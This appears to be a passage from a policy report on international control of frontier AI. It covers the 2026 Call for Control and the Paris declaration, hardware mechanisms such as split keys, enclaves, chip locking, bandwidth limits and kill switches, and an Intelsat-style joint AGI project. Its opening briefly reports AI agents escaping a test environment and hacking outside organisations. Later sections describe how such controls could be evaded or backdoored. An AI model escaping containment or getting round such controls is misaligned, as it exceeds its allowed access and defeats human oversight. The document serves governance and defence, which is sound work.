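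### The September and November declarations

Governments began to call for more testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives these incidents as background to a statement that Finland and Norway launched at the United Nations on 21 September.

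*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories ask companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

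The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, since only a legislature or regulator could make the tests compulsory. The Call is not binding and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Five of the testing network's ten members did not sign, including the two with the most experience of testing frontier models, Britain and the United States.

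A smaller group signed the Paris declaration on 9 November, after a meeting called by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society groups signed too, including LawZero, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

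The signatories commit to a common framework, with shared technical standards and tools, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They recognise that NAAIMES can help make results comparable, but give it no new authority. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Developers promise to accept qualified independent evaluators and to build ways to interrupt their models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

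National authorities still decide which safety standards apply. The declaration promises strict compliance with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. A Canadian regulator could therefore recognise a French standard or write its own.

The American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but the official list includes none of their governments. However, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* counts Japan among the supporters. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that China, Google and Meta have not signed either.

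Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that voluntary promises had failed before. His criticism applies most strongly to the promise to interrupt dangerous models, because a company would have to keep that promise when doing so was most expensive. The public repository is easier to monitor, since anyone will be able to see whether it exists and who has contributed.

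### Whether one state should accept another's test

Neither declaration commits a government to mutual recognition, which means accepting another state's test in place of its own. Governments have practical reasons to do so. CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests, and few governments have enough skilled staff to run a full set. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that no country can build shared certification bodies or mutual recognition alone.

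The joint exercises explain why governments hesitate to accept foreign certificates. If the choice of settings or judges can change a result, a state that accepts a certificate also accepts choices it may never have seen. Some governments also want to keep their own approach. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA he was sceptical that any single evaluator could set global standards.

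Official talks are at an earlier stage. A 2026 text from the Hiroshima Process, an AI initiative that the G7 started, promises discussions on making risk assessments more comparable, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Governments might more easily agree on a narrower kind of recognition. A government could accept another institute's measurements, such as how often a model breaks into a test network, but decide for itself what rate is acceptable. This would avoid most of the duplicated work. It would require full logs and a standard format, which the network's guidance and the Paris text both encourage.

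### Who sees dangerous findings

The governments that most need a warning about a dangerous model may be the last to receive the details. If a new model can break into the software that runs water systems, Kenya has as much reason to repair its systems as Britain does. But the details would also help an attacker, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. CEPA says the close British-American partnership on testing rests on the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which also includes Australia and Canada. The network's other six members are outside the alliance.

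The Paris commitment to publish "non-sensitive" findings does not define the term, so the institute that makes a discovery will probably decide whether it qualifies. Institutes could reduce the conflict between sharing and secrecy by quickly telling all members that a model is dangerous and which systems to protect, while telling only the developer and a few cleared specialists how to reproduce the attack. Bradley can even imagine Western institutes warning China about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

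### Testing a foreign company's model

A state can usually arrange access to a model more easily if the developer is based there. Canada's institute, for example, has a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian company Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Testing a foreign company's model usually depends on the company's goodwill. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, eight large developers agreed to let Britain's institute check their models before launch, but in 2024 *The Logic* reported that the institute had struggled to get access.

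Britain has since had more success in getting access to models, partly because it has expertise to offer. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share models with it before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the methods of likely attackers. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only non-American body allowed to assess the model. Within a week, AISI published a warning about the model's hacking ability.

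That access is fragile because a developer's own government can interfere, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked for American agencies to get access first. The European Union has a stronger position because of the Commission's powers under the AI Act. Smaller countries have neither Britain's expertise nor Europe's market, so the joint exercises and the promises made in Paris may be their main way to get access.

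Secure enclaves do not solve this problem. Beers and Toner point out that in every use of OpenMined's system before they wrote, the model's owner could refuse any question. They want laws requiring owners to accept important research. But such a law in Kenya would have little effect on a company with no staff and few customers there.

### The least demanding tester

As long as each state runs its own tests, sharing the results tends to let all of them benefit from the strictest ones. When OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the UK's AISI had found in GPT-5, users in every country got the safer model. Mutual recognition of certificates could instead lower the standard to that of the most lenient institute. A developer that expected its model to do badly in the UK's tests could have it certified elsewhere, and every state bound to accept that certificate would have to accept the model.

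An institute with little money could pass a dangerous model in good faith, because testers find fewer dangerous abilities when they give a model too few attempts, poor tools or a faulty test computer. A government that hoped to attract AI companies would also have little reason to pay for a better test.

Common guidance might similarly be weakened to a level that all ten members have the resources to meet. This would matter less if the guidance remained a minimum that stricter members could exceed, like the security rules in Urenco's treaty. The joint exercises could also help by showing which institutes regularly find less than the others in the same model. States that did recognise each other's tests would be safer if each kept the right to run a second test before a fixed deadline, but this right would be of little use unless the developer had also agreed to provide the model.

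## Technical means of holding control jointly

Coded locks on NATO's bombs let the United States keep weapons on an ally's soil without relying only on the ally's promises. Engineers have proposed similar controls for AI, which use cryptography, sealed hardware or deliberately slow cables to stop one partner from acting alone. Companies already sell some of the parts for other purposes, but most of the devices are still designs, and no government is known to use them to enforce an agreement with another.

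### Splitting a key among governments

A file of encrypted weights is useless without its key, which is a very long number. Secret sharing splits that number into shares so that any k of n holders can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose Aster, Brenn and Corvia want any two of them to be able to unlock the weights, and the key is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at the key. It gives each state one point on the line: (1, 10) to Aster, (2, 13) to Brenn and (3, 16) to Corvia. Aster and Corvia can combine their points to find that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. Going back one step from Aster's point gives them the key, 10 − 3 = 7.

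Aster alone has a single point, and lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, which removes the small hints that ordinary numbers would give. If the partners want to require three holders to agree, the computer uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

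*SecureRouter* (2026) uses a simpler scheme that splits a secret number into two random parts that add up to it. Both holders must take part to recover the number, as with the two keys to a Thor missile, and if either loses its part, the number is lost. The two-of-three rule still works if one share is lost or one government refuses to take part, but it also lets any two partners overrule the third.

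Secret sharing mainly secures control over model release. It could also secure control over data use if Aster encrypted its patient records and split the key. The method is mathematically proven and runs on an ordinary laptop. The holders have to trust whoever created the key, since the computer that generated it held the whole key and could have kept a copy. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes protecting a joint project's weights this way, "if technically feasible".

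Chips need readable weights to run a model, so once Aster and Brenn have sent their shares of the weights to Corvia's data centre, the split no longer protects the weights from an engineer there. The partners therefore have to trust the machine that runs the model as well as the mathematics used to split the weights.

### Enclaves and signed reports

A secure enclave, like the one in the OpenMined trial, is meant to make the machine trustworthy. It keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside the processor. The certificate that the trial's participants could check was a remote attestation, a signed report of what code a machine is running.

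Three governments could share control of a model by combining secret sharing with features that Nvidia's H100 chip already has. The factory fuses secret keys into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its basic software, and it can then issue a report on its software, signed with a key that outsiders can trace back to Nvidia. Each government would compare this report with the program they had all agreed to run and, if the two matched, send its share of the model's decryption key to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave would rebuild the key and run the model, so no government would ever hold the whole key.

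Enclaves can secure data use as well as evaluation, so Corvia's chips could train on Aster's records without Corvia's staff seeing them. Enclaves can also support control over release, but only if the agreed program is sound. A signed report shows which program is running, but the partners still have to make sure that the program doesn't write the weights to an unprotected disk.

Enclaves are in commercial use, though for less demanding purposes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to run models in them for customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is more cautious about using enclaves to police an agreement, citing an earlier finding that those on AI chips could not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which includes all frontier training. Researchers have also repeatedly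 broken Intel's older enclaves, for example by interfering with the processor's voltage.

These attacks matter more between states than between a cloud company and its customers, because a host government could spend years privately measuring the machines' power use or opening them up. Gekker and colleagues say that present enclaves were not built to withstand sustained attacks by such capable adversaries. They propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request, which would leave far fewer ways to attack it. They expect it to take several more years. The device would still output the model's answers, which someone could collect and use to train an imitation.

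### Weights that only named chips can run

An owner can also tie a model to particular chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in or out. Whenever weights leave the enclosure, this processor encrypts them so that only certain other enclosures can decrypt them. Brenn could send a model to a thousand specified chips in Aster, and a copy on any other chip would be unusable. Under the proposal, a sensor would erase an enclosure's keys if someone opened it, and could also burn out tiny fuses to ruin the chip.

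These devices would secure the power over model release and partly secure the power over chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that the devices should accept a change to the rules they enforce only if enough of the named parties approve it.

The chips could also need regular permission to keep working. Under one version, they would stop unless they received a software update every three months or so. Governments could then refuse permission later, which NATO's locks do not allow. But if a dispute among the partners kept the next update from being signed, the chips would shut down. The designers' list of possible rules includes "irrevocably allowed workloads", and partners could protect hospitals by putting medical use in that category, though each such exception would weaken the threat of withholding permission.

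Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the necessary hardware to all leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Engineers could go faster by fitting a guarantee processor to existing chips, perhaps in place of the network card, but an attacker could detach it more easily. Changing only the chips' basic software would be even faster but would give weaker protection.

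Experts differ on how strong the enclosure must be. Ansari argues that it only needs to show evidence of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations rather than making them impossible. That standard suits a limit on the size of training runs, since the other states can respond when they find a broken seal. It is too weak for protecting model weights, because a copy may already be in another country by the time an inspector finds the broken seal.

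### A release key held by a third party

Model locking uses similar hardware to separate training a model from releasing it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of a plan for halting dangerous training runs. The chips encrypt the weights during training, so the developer can train and test the model on those chips but cannot run it elsewhere without a key. A third party, such as a regulator, a treaty body or a group of evaluators, studies the test results and decides whether to hand over the key. Several parties could share the key, so releasing the model would need their joint consent.

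This lets an evaluator delay a release. If Brenn's institute held a necessary share of the key, Corvia could not sell access from its ordinary data centres before the tests were finished. Everyone would have to trust the key holders to judge fairly and keep the key safe, and trust the maker of the locking chips.

Locking gives much less protection against use inside the laboratory, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have to run a model to test it, so Corvia's army could take over the laboratory and use the model there. The model stays where it is until the holders agree to release it, but they can't take back a lasting key once they have given it out. They could avoid this by issuing keys that expire and work only on named chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that model locking would take one to five years to develop.

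### Fast links inside a group and slow links outside

Controlling the cables between chips requires no secret keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes arranging AI chips in "pods" of 128. Links inside a pod would carry more than 400 gigabits per second, while the link from one pod to another would carry only 1 megabit per second. Such a data centre could run models but would take impractically long to train a large one. This would secure control over the interconnect and let a supplier state allow a host many chips while limiting their use.

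It works because training sends far more data between pods than answering questions does. In ordinary large-scale training, each pod has a copy of the model, processes its own batch of text and calculates a correction to every weight. The pods then have to exchange and average their corrections before starting the next batch. A pod that only answers questions receives and sends only text.

Scher and Thiergart base their figures on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights. One full set of corrections, at 16 bits each, is about 6.5 trillion bits.

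| Link | Speed | Time to send one set of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a pod | 400 gigabits per second | 16 seconds |
| Between pods | 1 megabit per second | 75 days |

In Meta's training run, the chips finished a batch about every six seconds, and each batch needs a new exchange of data. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod could read some 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At 17 bits per token, that text takes 0.68 megabits per second, which fits through the slow link. Uncompressed training traffic needs about 1.5 million times as much capacity as the text.

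Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt the limit's long-term value because training methods that need less communication weaken it. Scher and Thiergart call their figures illustrative and expect regulators would have to keep revising them.

The limit also hinders ordinary work. The weights take up as much space as the corrections, so loading the model into a pod would also take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that briefly opens the fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours. Models that produce pictures or video might need more capacity than the limit allows.

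A similar cap on the cable leaving a data centre could slow the theft of weights. It would have to be stricter, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once.

The partners could keep their code, data and weights private from one another, but they would have to trust the inspectors, the cameras and the supplier of the network equipment. Inspectors would also need to rule out hidden connections, for example by putting each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the system could be ready in under two years. It is easy to install partly because it uses ordinary cables and switches, but this also makes it easy to remove. A host that left the agreement could reconnect its pods long before anyone could stop it. Limits built into the chips would be harder to undo.

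### One model at two sites

Partners could also split the model between them so that the whole of it is never in one place. A large model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Aster could hold the first half of the stack and Corvia the second. Aster's chips would turn each token into a long list of numbers and send the list to Corvia, whose chips would finish the calculation and choose the next token. Neither state could run the model alone, and either could stop it at any moment by disconnecting the cable between them.

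This arrangement gives each state a veto over release for as long as the model is in service, which a split key does not, and the states don't have to wait for new chips. Each state still has to trust the other not to steal its half and to keep the service running.

Dividing a model between two sites requires a fast connection. For each token, Llama 3.1 405B would have to send a list of 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each between the sites, or about 262,000 bits, compared with 17 bits for the token itself. A link of 1 megabit per second could carry only about four tokens a second for all users together. Partners would therefore have to choose between dividing a large model across two sites and keeping the slow link that is supposed to prevent joint training.

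A single theft could also end the arrangement, since a state that stole the other half would have the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a defense designed for groups that train a model together over a network. The participants regularly change their pieces in ways that cancel out. In a simplified example, Aster's last step might multiply every number by 5 on Monday while Corvia's first step divides it by 5. On Tuesday they use 3 instead. The model's answers stay the same, but Aster's half from Monday does not work with Corvia's half from Tuesday. The real changes are far more complicated, and the paper estimates that joining pieces from different times would cost about as much as training a new model. A thief who got both halves from the same day would still succeed.

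If the sites divide the layers, each can read its own weights, and Aster can also read the users' questions. A more private method splits each weight and each part of a question into two random shares, one held at each site. To add two secret numbers, each site adds its own shares. Multiplication takes more work, as the example of 6 × 7 shows.

Beforehand, the sites receive shares of two random numbers, say 4 and 5, and of their product, 20. Neither site knows these numbers. The sites work out and reveal only the differences between the secret numbers and the random ones, 6 − 4 = 2 and 7 − 5 = 2. No one can learn anything about 6 or 7 from these differences without knowing the random numbers. The answer is 20 + (2 × 5) + (2 × 4) + (2 × 2) = 42. The sites can calculate this from their shares, so each ends up with a share of 42 without seeing 6, 7 or 42.

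*SecureRouter* uses this method between a model's owner and its user. It assumes that both sides follow the procedure, though they may try to learn what they can from it. Governments could not rely on that assumption, because a partner might send false numbers to spoil the answers. They would also have to trust the source of the random numbers. *Federated Inference* (2026) extends the method to several models and combines their protected answers into a weighted average. States could use this to pool models without showing them to one another. But the sites have to exchange masked numbers throughout the calculation, which makes the method far slower than ordinary computing and, for now, impractical for a frontier model with many users.

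### What was ready in 2026

In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI through hardware, including most of those above, on a scale from methods that governments could use immediately to ideas that nobody has begun to build.

| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Usable now |
| Limiting the size of clusters with outside network equipment | Near-term |
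| Attestation using the enclaves already on sale | Near-term |
| Enclaves and attestation strong enough for agreements between states | Needs research |
| Sealed guarantee processors | Needs research |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research |
| Network limits built into chips | Speculative |
| Training runs that start only when several governments sign | Speculative |

The last rating reflects the lack of hardware that would reliably block an unsigned run. The mathematics of joint approval is well understood, but Ansari found no prototype of such hardware, and no agreed answer to what should happen if a signatory doesn't respond. He also warns that the research could take about as long as the period when only a few companies make advanced chips. If chipmaking spreads first, a state that disliked the locks could buy chips without them.

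In a second survey, published in September, Ansari looked at twenty methods that apply while a model is answering requests. Fifteen used technology already in commercial service, but none of the twenty was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. A host like Corvia would be in that position, so a partnership could not yet rely on these methods to restrain it.

Proposals for AI treaties reflect this gap to some extent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, five limits on network speed, four kill switches and three licences that chips must renew. As a fallback for cases where inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting the power. This is crude, but inspectors can confirm that it has worked.

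### The chipmaker's hidden access

Most of these devices depend on a chip that does only what its designers say it does. Its maker could have left a secret way in, known as a backdoor, or kept copies of the keys it fused into the chips. Gekker and colleagues note that in today's enclaves the hardware vendor manages the keys by default, so even an honest vendor, or a government that could compel it, might be able to produce a convincing false report of what a machine is running.

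A backdoor in the chips would upset the balance among the three invented states. They hold equal shares of the key, but Brenn's firms make the chips, so Brenn could use the backdoor to read the weights as soon as the other two agreed to unlock them. Aster and Corvia could never be certain that the chips had no backdoor, and might reject them for that reason even if Brenn had not installed one.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists three ways for states to gain confidence in a hardware design: examining an existing one, developing a new one together, or using redundant designs. With redundant designs, one state might put its own checking device beside another's, so that a flaw in either would not defeat both. Publishing the design also helps, but the partners still need to know that the factory followed it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025),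 in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count confirming this among the unsolved problems. An inspector would have to scan a finished chip and match its layout to the published plans.

Baker and colleagues would rather not depend on the chip alone. States could attach devices that both sides have examined to record traffic between chips or measure their power use, then compare the results with the operator's declarations. These devices can be fitted to chips that nobody fully trusts, though researchers still have to work out how to analyse the recordings. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the hardware. If a device can shut something down as well as observe it, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

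*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need a processor trusted by all parties. It records the traffic on the cable connecting a whole cluster to the outside world, and this record can later be checked against the operator's account of what the cluster did. The method can't reveal anything about a second cluster that the operator never declared. To find one, the partners would need the older methods of tracking chip sales, monitoring power use and inspecting sites in person.

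## Intelsat and the plan for a joint AI project modelled on it

In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published a proposal for nine states to build advanced AI in a joint project. The United States would hold most of the votes, but its allies would hold enough of the split keys and kill switches to stop it from taking over. The proposal borrows its voting rules from the binding treaties behind Intelsat, an organisation of states that built the first worldwide satellite communications network in the 1960s.

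### How Intelsat began

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first man into space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides what the United States could do to win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a field in which the Americans were ahead. Kennedy announced both plans to Congress in May.

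The telephone company AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, had already told regulators that it wanted to build a satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the government did not leave the job to AT&T. The company was working on satellites that move across the sky and need expensive ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government wanted to connect those countries to spread American influence and counter communism. The armed forces preferred satellites that stay above one spot on the equator, because these work with simpler ground stations. In 1962 Congress therefore created a new company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). Telephone companies owned half of it and the public owned the rest, and the president appointed three of its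 fifteen directors. According to Gleason, an American official who testified about Intelsat in 1997, an international organisation also spread the risk of building the system.

American officials kept the negotiations small and avoided the United Nations, where the Soviet Union might have stalled the talks and poorer countries would probably have demanded one vote each. The Europeans bargained as a bloc. They considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they settled for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan to counterbalance the Europeans. The agreements were ready to sign in August 1964, two years after Congress had created Comsat.

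### Votes that followed money

Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), each Intelsat member paid a fixed share of the system's estimated $200 million cost and held the same share of the ownership and votes. The shares reflected each member's expected use of the system. The United States had 61%, the European members had 30.5% between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

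A committee of the members tried to decide unanimously and voted by majority when it could not. Majority voting alone would have let the United States win every vote, so the agreement listed fourteen matters on which the largest member needed the support of others with at least 12.5% of the votes. These matters included the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts. Canada, Australia and Japan together held less than 12.5%, so the United States also needed some European support.

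The Europeans could not use this power to block the first global network indefinitely. If the committee had not settled the choice of satellite after sixty days, the extra support required fell to 8.5%, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The same rule applied to budgets, contracts and launches for the network. A veto that expires is useful for any project in which a long delay would do more harm than a poor decision.

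New members could take up to 17% of the shares, with every existing member giving up the same proportion of its own. At that limit the United States would still have had 50.6%, so the other members could never outvote it. In practice, though, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

Comsat managed the system day to day under the committee's general policies. It prepared budgets, recommended satellites, chose contractors and ran the network, but needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. Comsat, an American company, was thus both the largest owner and the manager. Intelsat moved quickly under this arrangement, launching its first satellite in April 1965 and reaching every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

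### What the allies gained and resented

The allies got a satellite service years before they could have built one, a return on their investment, and a say in how the system developed. They could own the ground stations on their territory and use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties. A member could leave with three months' notice if it paid its share of the costs already committed.

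Members other than the United States resented how little of the contract work they received. The committee and Comsat were supposed to spread contracts among members roughly in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. American companies had a long head start, so they usually made the best bids. By 1972 the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat spent 92% of its money there.

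Rockets caused a more serious quarrel. The rule on sharing inventions did not cover them, and only the United States could launch the allies' satellites. From 1965, American policy was to refuse help with foreign communications satellites unless their owners followed Intelsat's rules. The United States could therefore hold back a competitor by withholding its rockets, which Intelsat did not own and whose use its members could not vote on.

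France and West Germany ran into this policy in 1968, when they asked NASA to launch their two Symphonie satellites. NASA agreed on condition that the satellites were experimental, which the French and Germans took as a refusal to launch a commercial system. Europe's own rocket then failed, and in 1974 the two governments accepted the condition. By then Europe had decided to build a new rocket, Ariane, partly because of the American restrictions, which were meant to prevent competition. Ariane went on to win most of the world's commercial launches.

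### The 1973 agreement and privatisation

The arrangements of 1964 were explicitly temporary. The Americans had accepted this to get a quick deal on favourable terms, and the Europeans expected to bargain from a stronger position later. Negotiations began in 1969 and produced the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect on 12 February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and required Comsat to hand management over to Intelsat by 1979. Every country had one vote in a new assembly, and members could now set up separate regional systems if they first consulted the assembly.

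The United States and the Europeans disagreed about what would happen if the assembly could not agree on a regional system. In October 1970 the United States told the Europeans that it would launch their satellites unless the assembly decided against them. The Europeans understood this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to object. In February 1971 the Americans said that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members, so Europe needed 26 votes under the first interpretation and 52 under the second. In a letter during the negotiations, the State Department called for wording that would "eliminate any possible ambiguity", but the final text was still ambiguous, and American officials later used it to justify both softer and harder policies.

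Intelsat lost business to domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Because it had to charge all countries the same prices, competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices in poor ones too. The end of the Cold War removed the main American reason for subsidising this arrangement. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### The plan for nine founders

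Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a similar organisation to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The core idea is to give the allies real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States make the rest. The plan's author calls it work in progress, does not expect to pursue it further and assumes that many details are wrong.

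The founders would be the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that matter to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan has chip factories but would not be a founder, in the hope that leaving it out would make China more willing to join. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states.

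Members would need the organisation's approval to train any other model with more than 10^27 operations, and would have to accept checks that such a model was not learning to automate AI research. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing" and would receive some of the profits, access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with all other non-members.

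In the draft treaty attached to the plan, the major decisions are:

- which company develops the AGI
- limits on the values and rules that the developer builds into it, for example to prevent loyalty to one country or person
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to give a private company the intellectual property
- whether to exclude a would-be member, and which outsiders are in good standing
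- how to enforce the project's agreements and amend the treaty

Everything else is an ordinary decision unless the treaty provides otherwise. This leaves the United States in control of several powers that states might want to share.

| Power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Data use | The United States, by ordinary vote |
| Evaluation | The members jointly, through a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes |
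| Release | The members jointly, as a major decision |
| Chips | The host states, with half of the computing power in the United States |
| Interconnect | The United States, by ordinary vote |
| Security review | The United States, by ordinary vote |

The list of major decisions also omits the approval of training runs outside the project. Unless members treated approval as enforcement, the United States could approve a large run by one of its own companies and refuse a German one. Accepting a ban on outside training is the allies' largest concession, so they would have good reason to insist that exceptions be decided jointly.

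### Working the votes

As in Intelsat, voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. Other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would have no vote.

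An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States could make it alone. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67%, only a third of a percentage point more than required. The eight allies would hold about 1.9% each on average, so without support from other countries, a major decision would need almost every founder's vote.

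The result changes if companies buy the shares. If they held the whole 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes. The United States would have 52 of those 77, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds without allies.

This outcome depends on who invests. If governments bought more than one of the 23 percentage points, the American share of the votes would fall below two-thirds. That assumes the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, which the plan does not make clear. If that 10% carries no votes, governments would have to buy more than 11 points for the American share to fall below two-thirds.

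The rule that six founders must agree would then be the main check on the United States, which would need the support of five of its eight allies, so any four could block it. But the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, heavy investment by companies could give the United States sole control over release. It could then also amend the treaty alone, because amendments are major decisions too.

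Intelsat's formula was safer because it required a fixed amount of support from other members on top of the largest member's votes. Selling shares to a company that had no votes could not have removed that requirement. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the formula or simply write the six-founder rule into the treaty.

### Unlocking the weights without the United States

Each founder would hold a share of the key to the project's encrypted weights, and any six could unlock them together. The aim is to stop the United States from taking the finished model for itself, since it would need five allies to unlock an encrypted copy.

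The same rule lets six allies unlock the weights without the United States, even though they could never win a vote to do so. All the shareholders other than the United States together have only 48% of the equity. Half of the project's chips would be on the allies' territory, so they could also run the model there.

Some allies might welcome this as insurance against an American takeover, but American negotiators would be unlikely to accept it. One remedy is to require the American share and any five of the eight allied shares, so that the keys match the votes. Engineers could split the key in two, give one part to the United States and divide the other among the allies. But the United States could then make the weights unusable by withholding or losing its part. Under the original rule, that would happen only if at least four founders withheld or lost their shares.

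Neither version protects weights that are already running on chips in an American data centre, so the allies would still need a way to stop the machines.

### What each extra veto costs

The plan does not require unanimity because that would make proposals much less likely to pass. Suppose each of the nine founders has an independent 80% chance of approving a proposal. The chance that all nine approve is 0.8⁹, or 13%. The chance that at least six approve is 91%, the sum of the chances that exactly six (17.6%), seven (30.2%), eight (30.2%) and nine (13.4%) approve.

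The rule is stricter than approval by any six of the nine countries, because no proposal can pass without American votes. The chance that the United States and at least five of the eight allies approve is 75%, and even this figure assumes that the proposal also gets two-thirds of the votes. America's veto therefore blocks more proposals than the requirement for five allies does.

Kill switches raise the opposite problem, since one government might be able to stop everything. Under the plan, leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, but it isn't clear whether one leader could act alone. If one could, and each of the nine had a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that nobody did would be 0.95⁹, or 63%. There would then be a 37% chance of a shutdown in any one year and a 90% chance over five years.

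| Founders needed to shut the project down | Chance of a shutdown each year |
|---|---|
| Any one | 37% |
| Any two | 7% |
| Any three | Under 1% |

Allied governments often follow one another rather than deciding independently, so unanimous approval would occur more than 13% of the time. Fear also spreads, so an emergency that made one leader want a shutdown would probably alarm others. Requiring two or three founders to agree would therefore prevent most shutdowns caused by one government's panic or grievance, while still allowing justified ones. The rule would be less useful if the allies had only minutes to act and could not reach one another.

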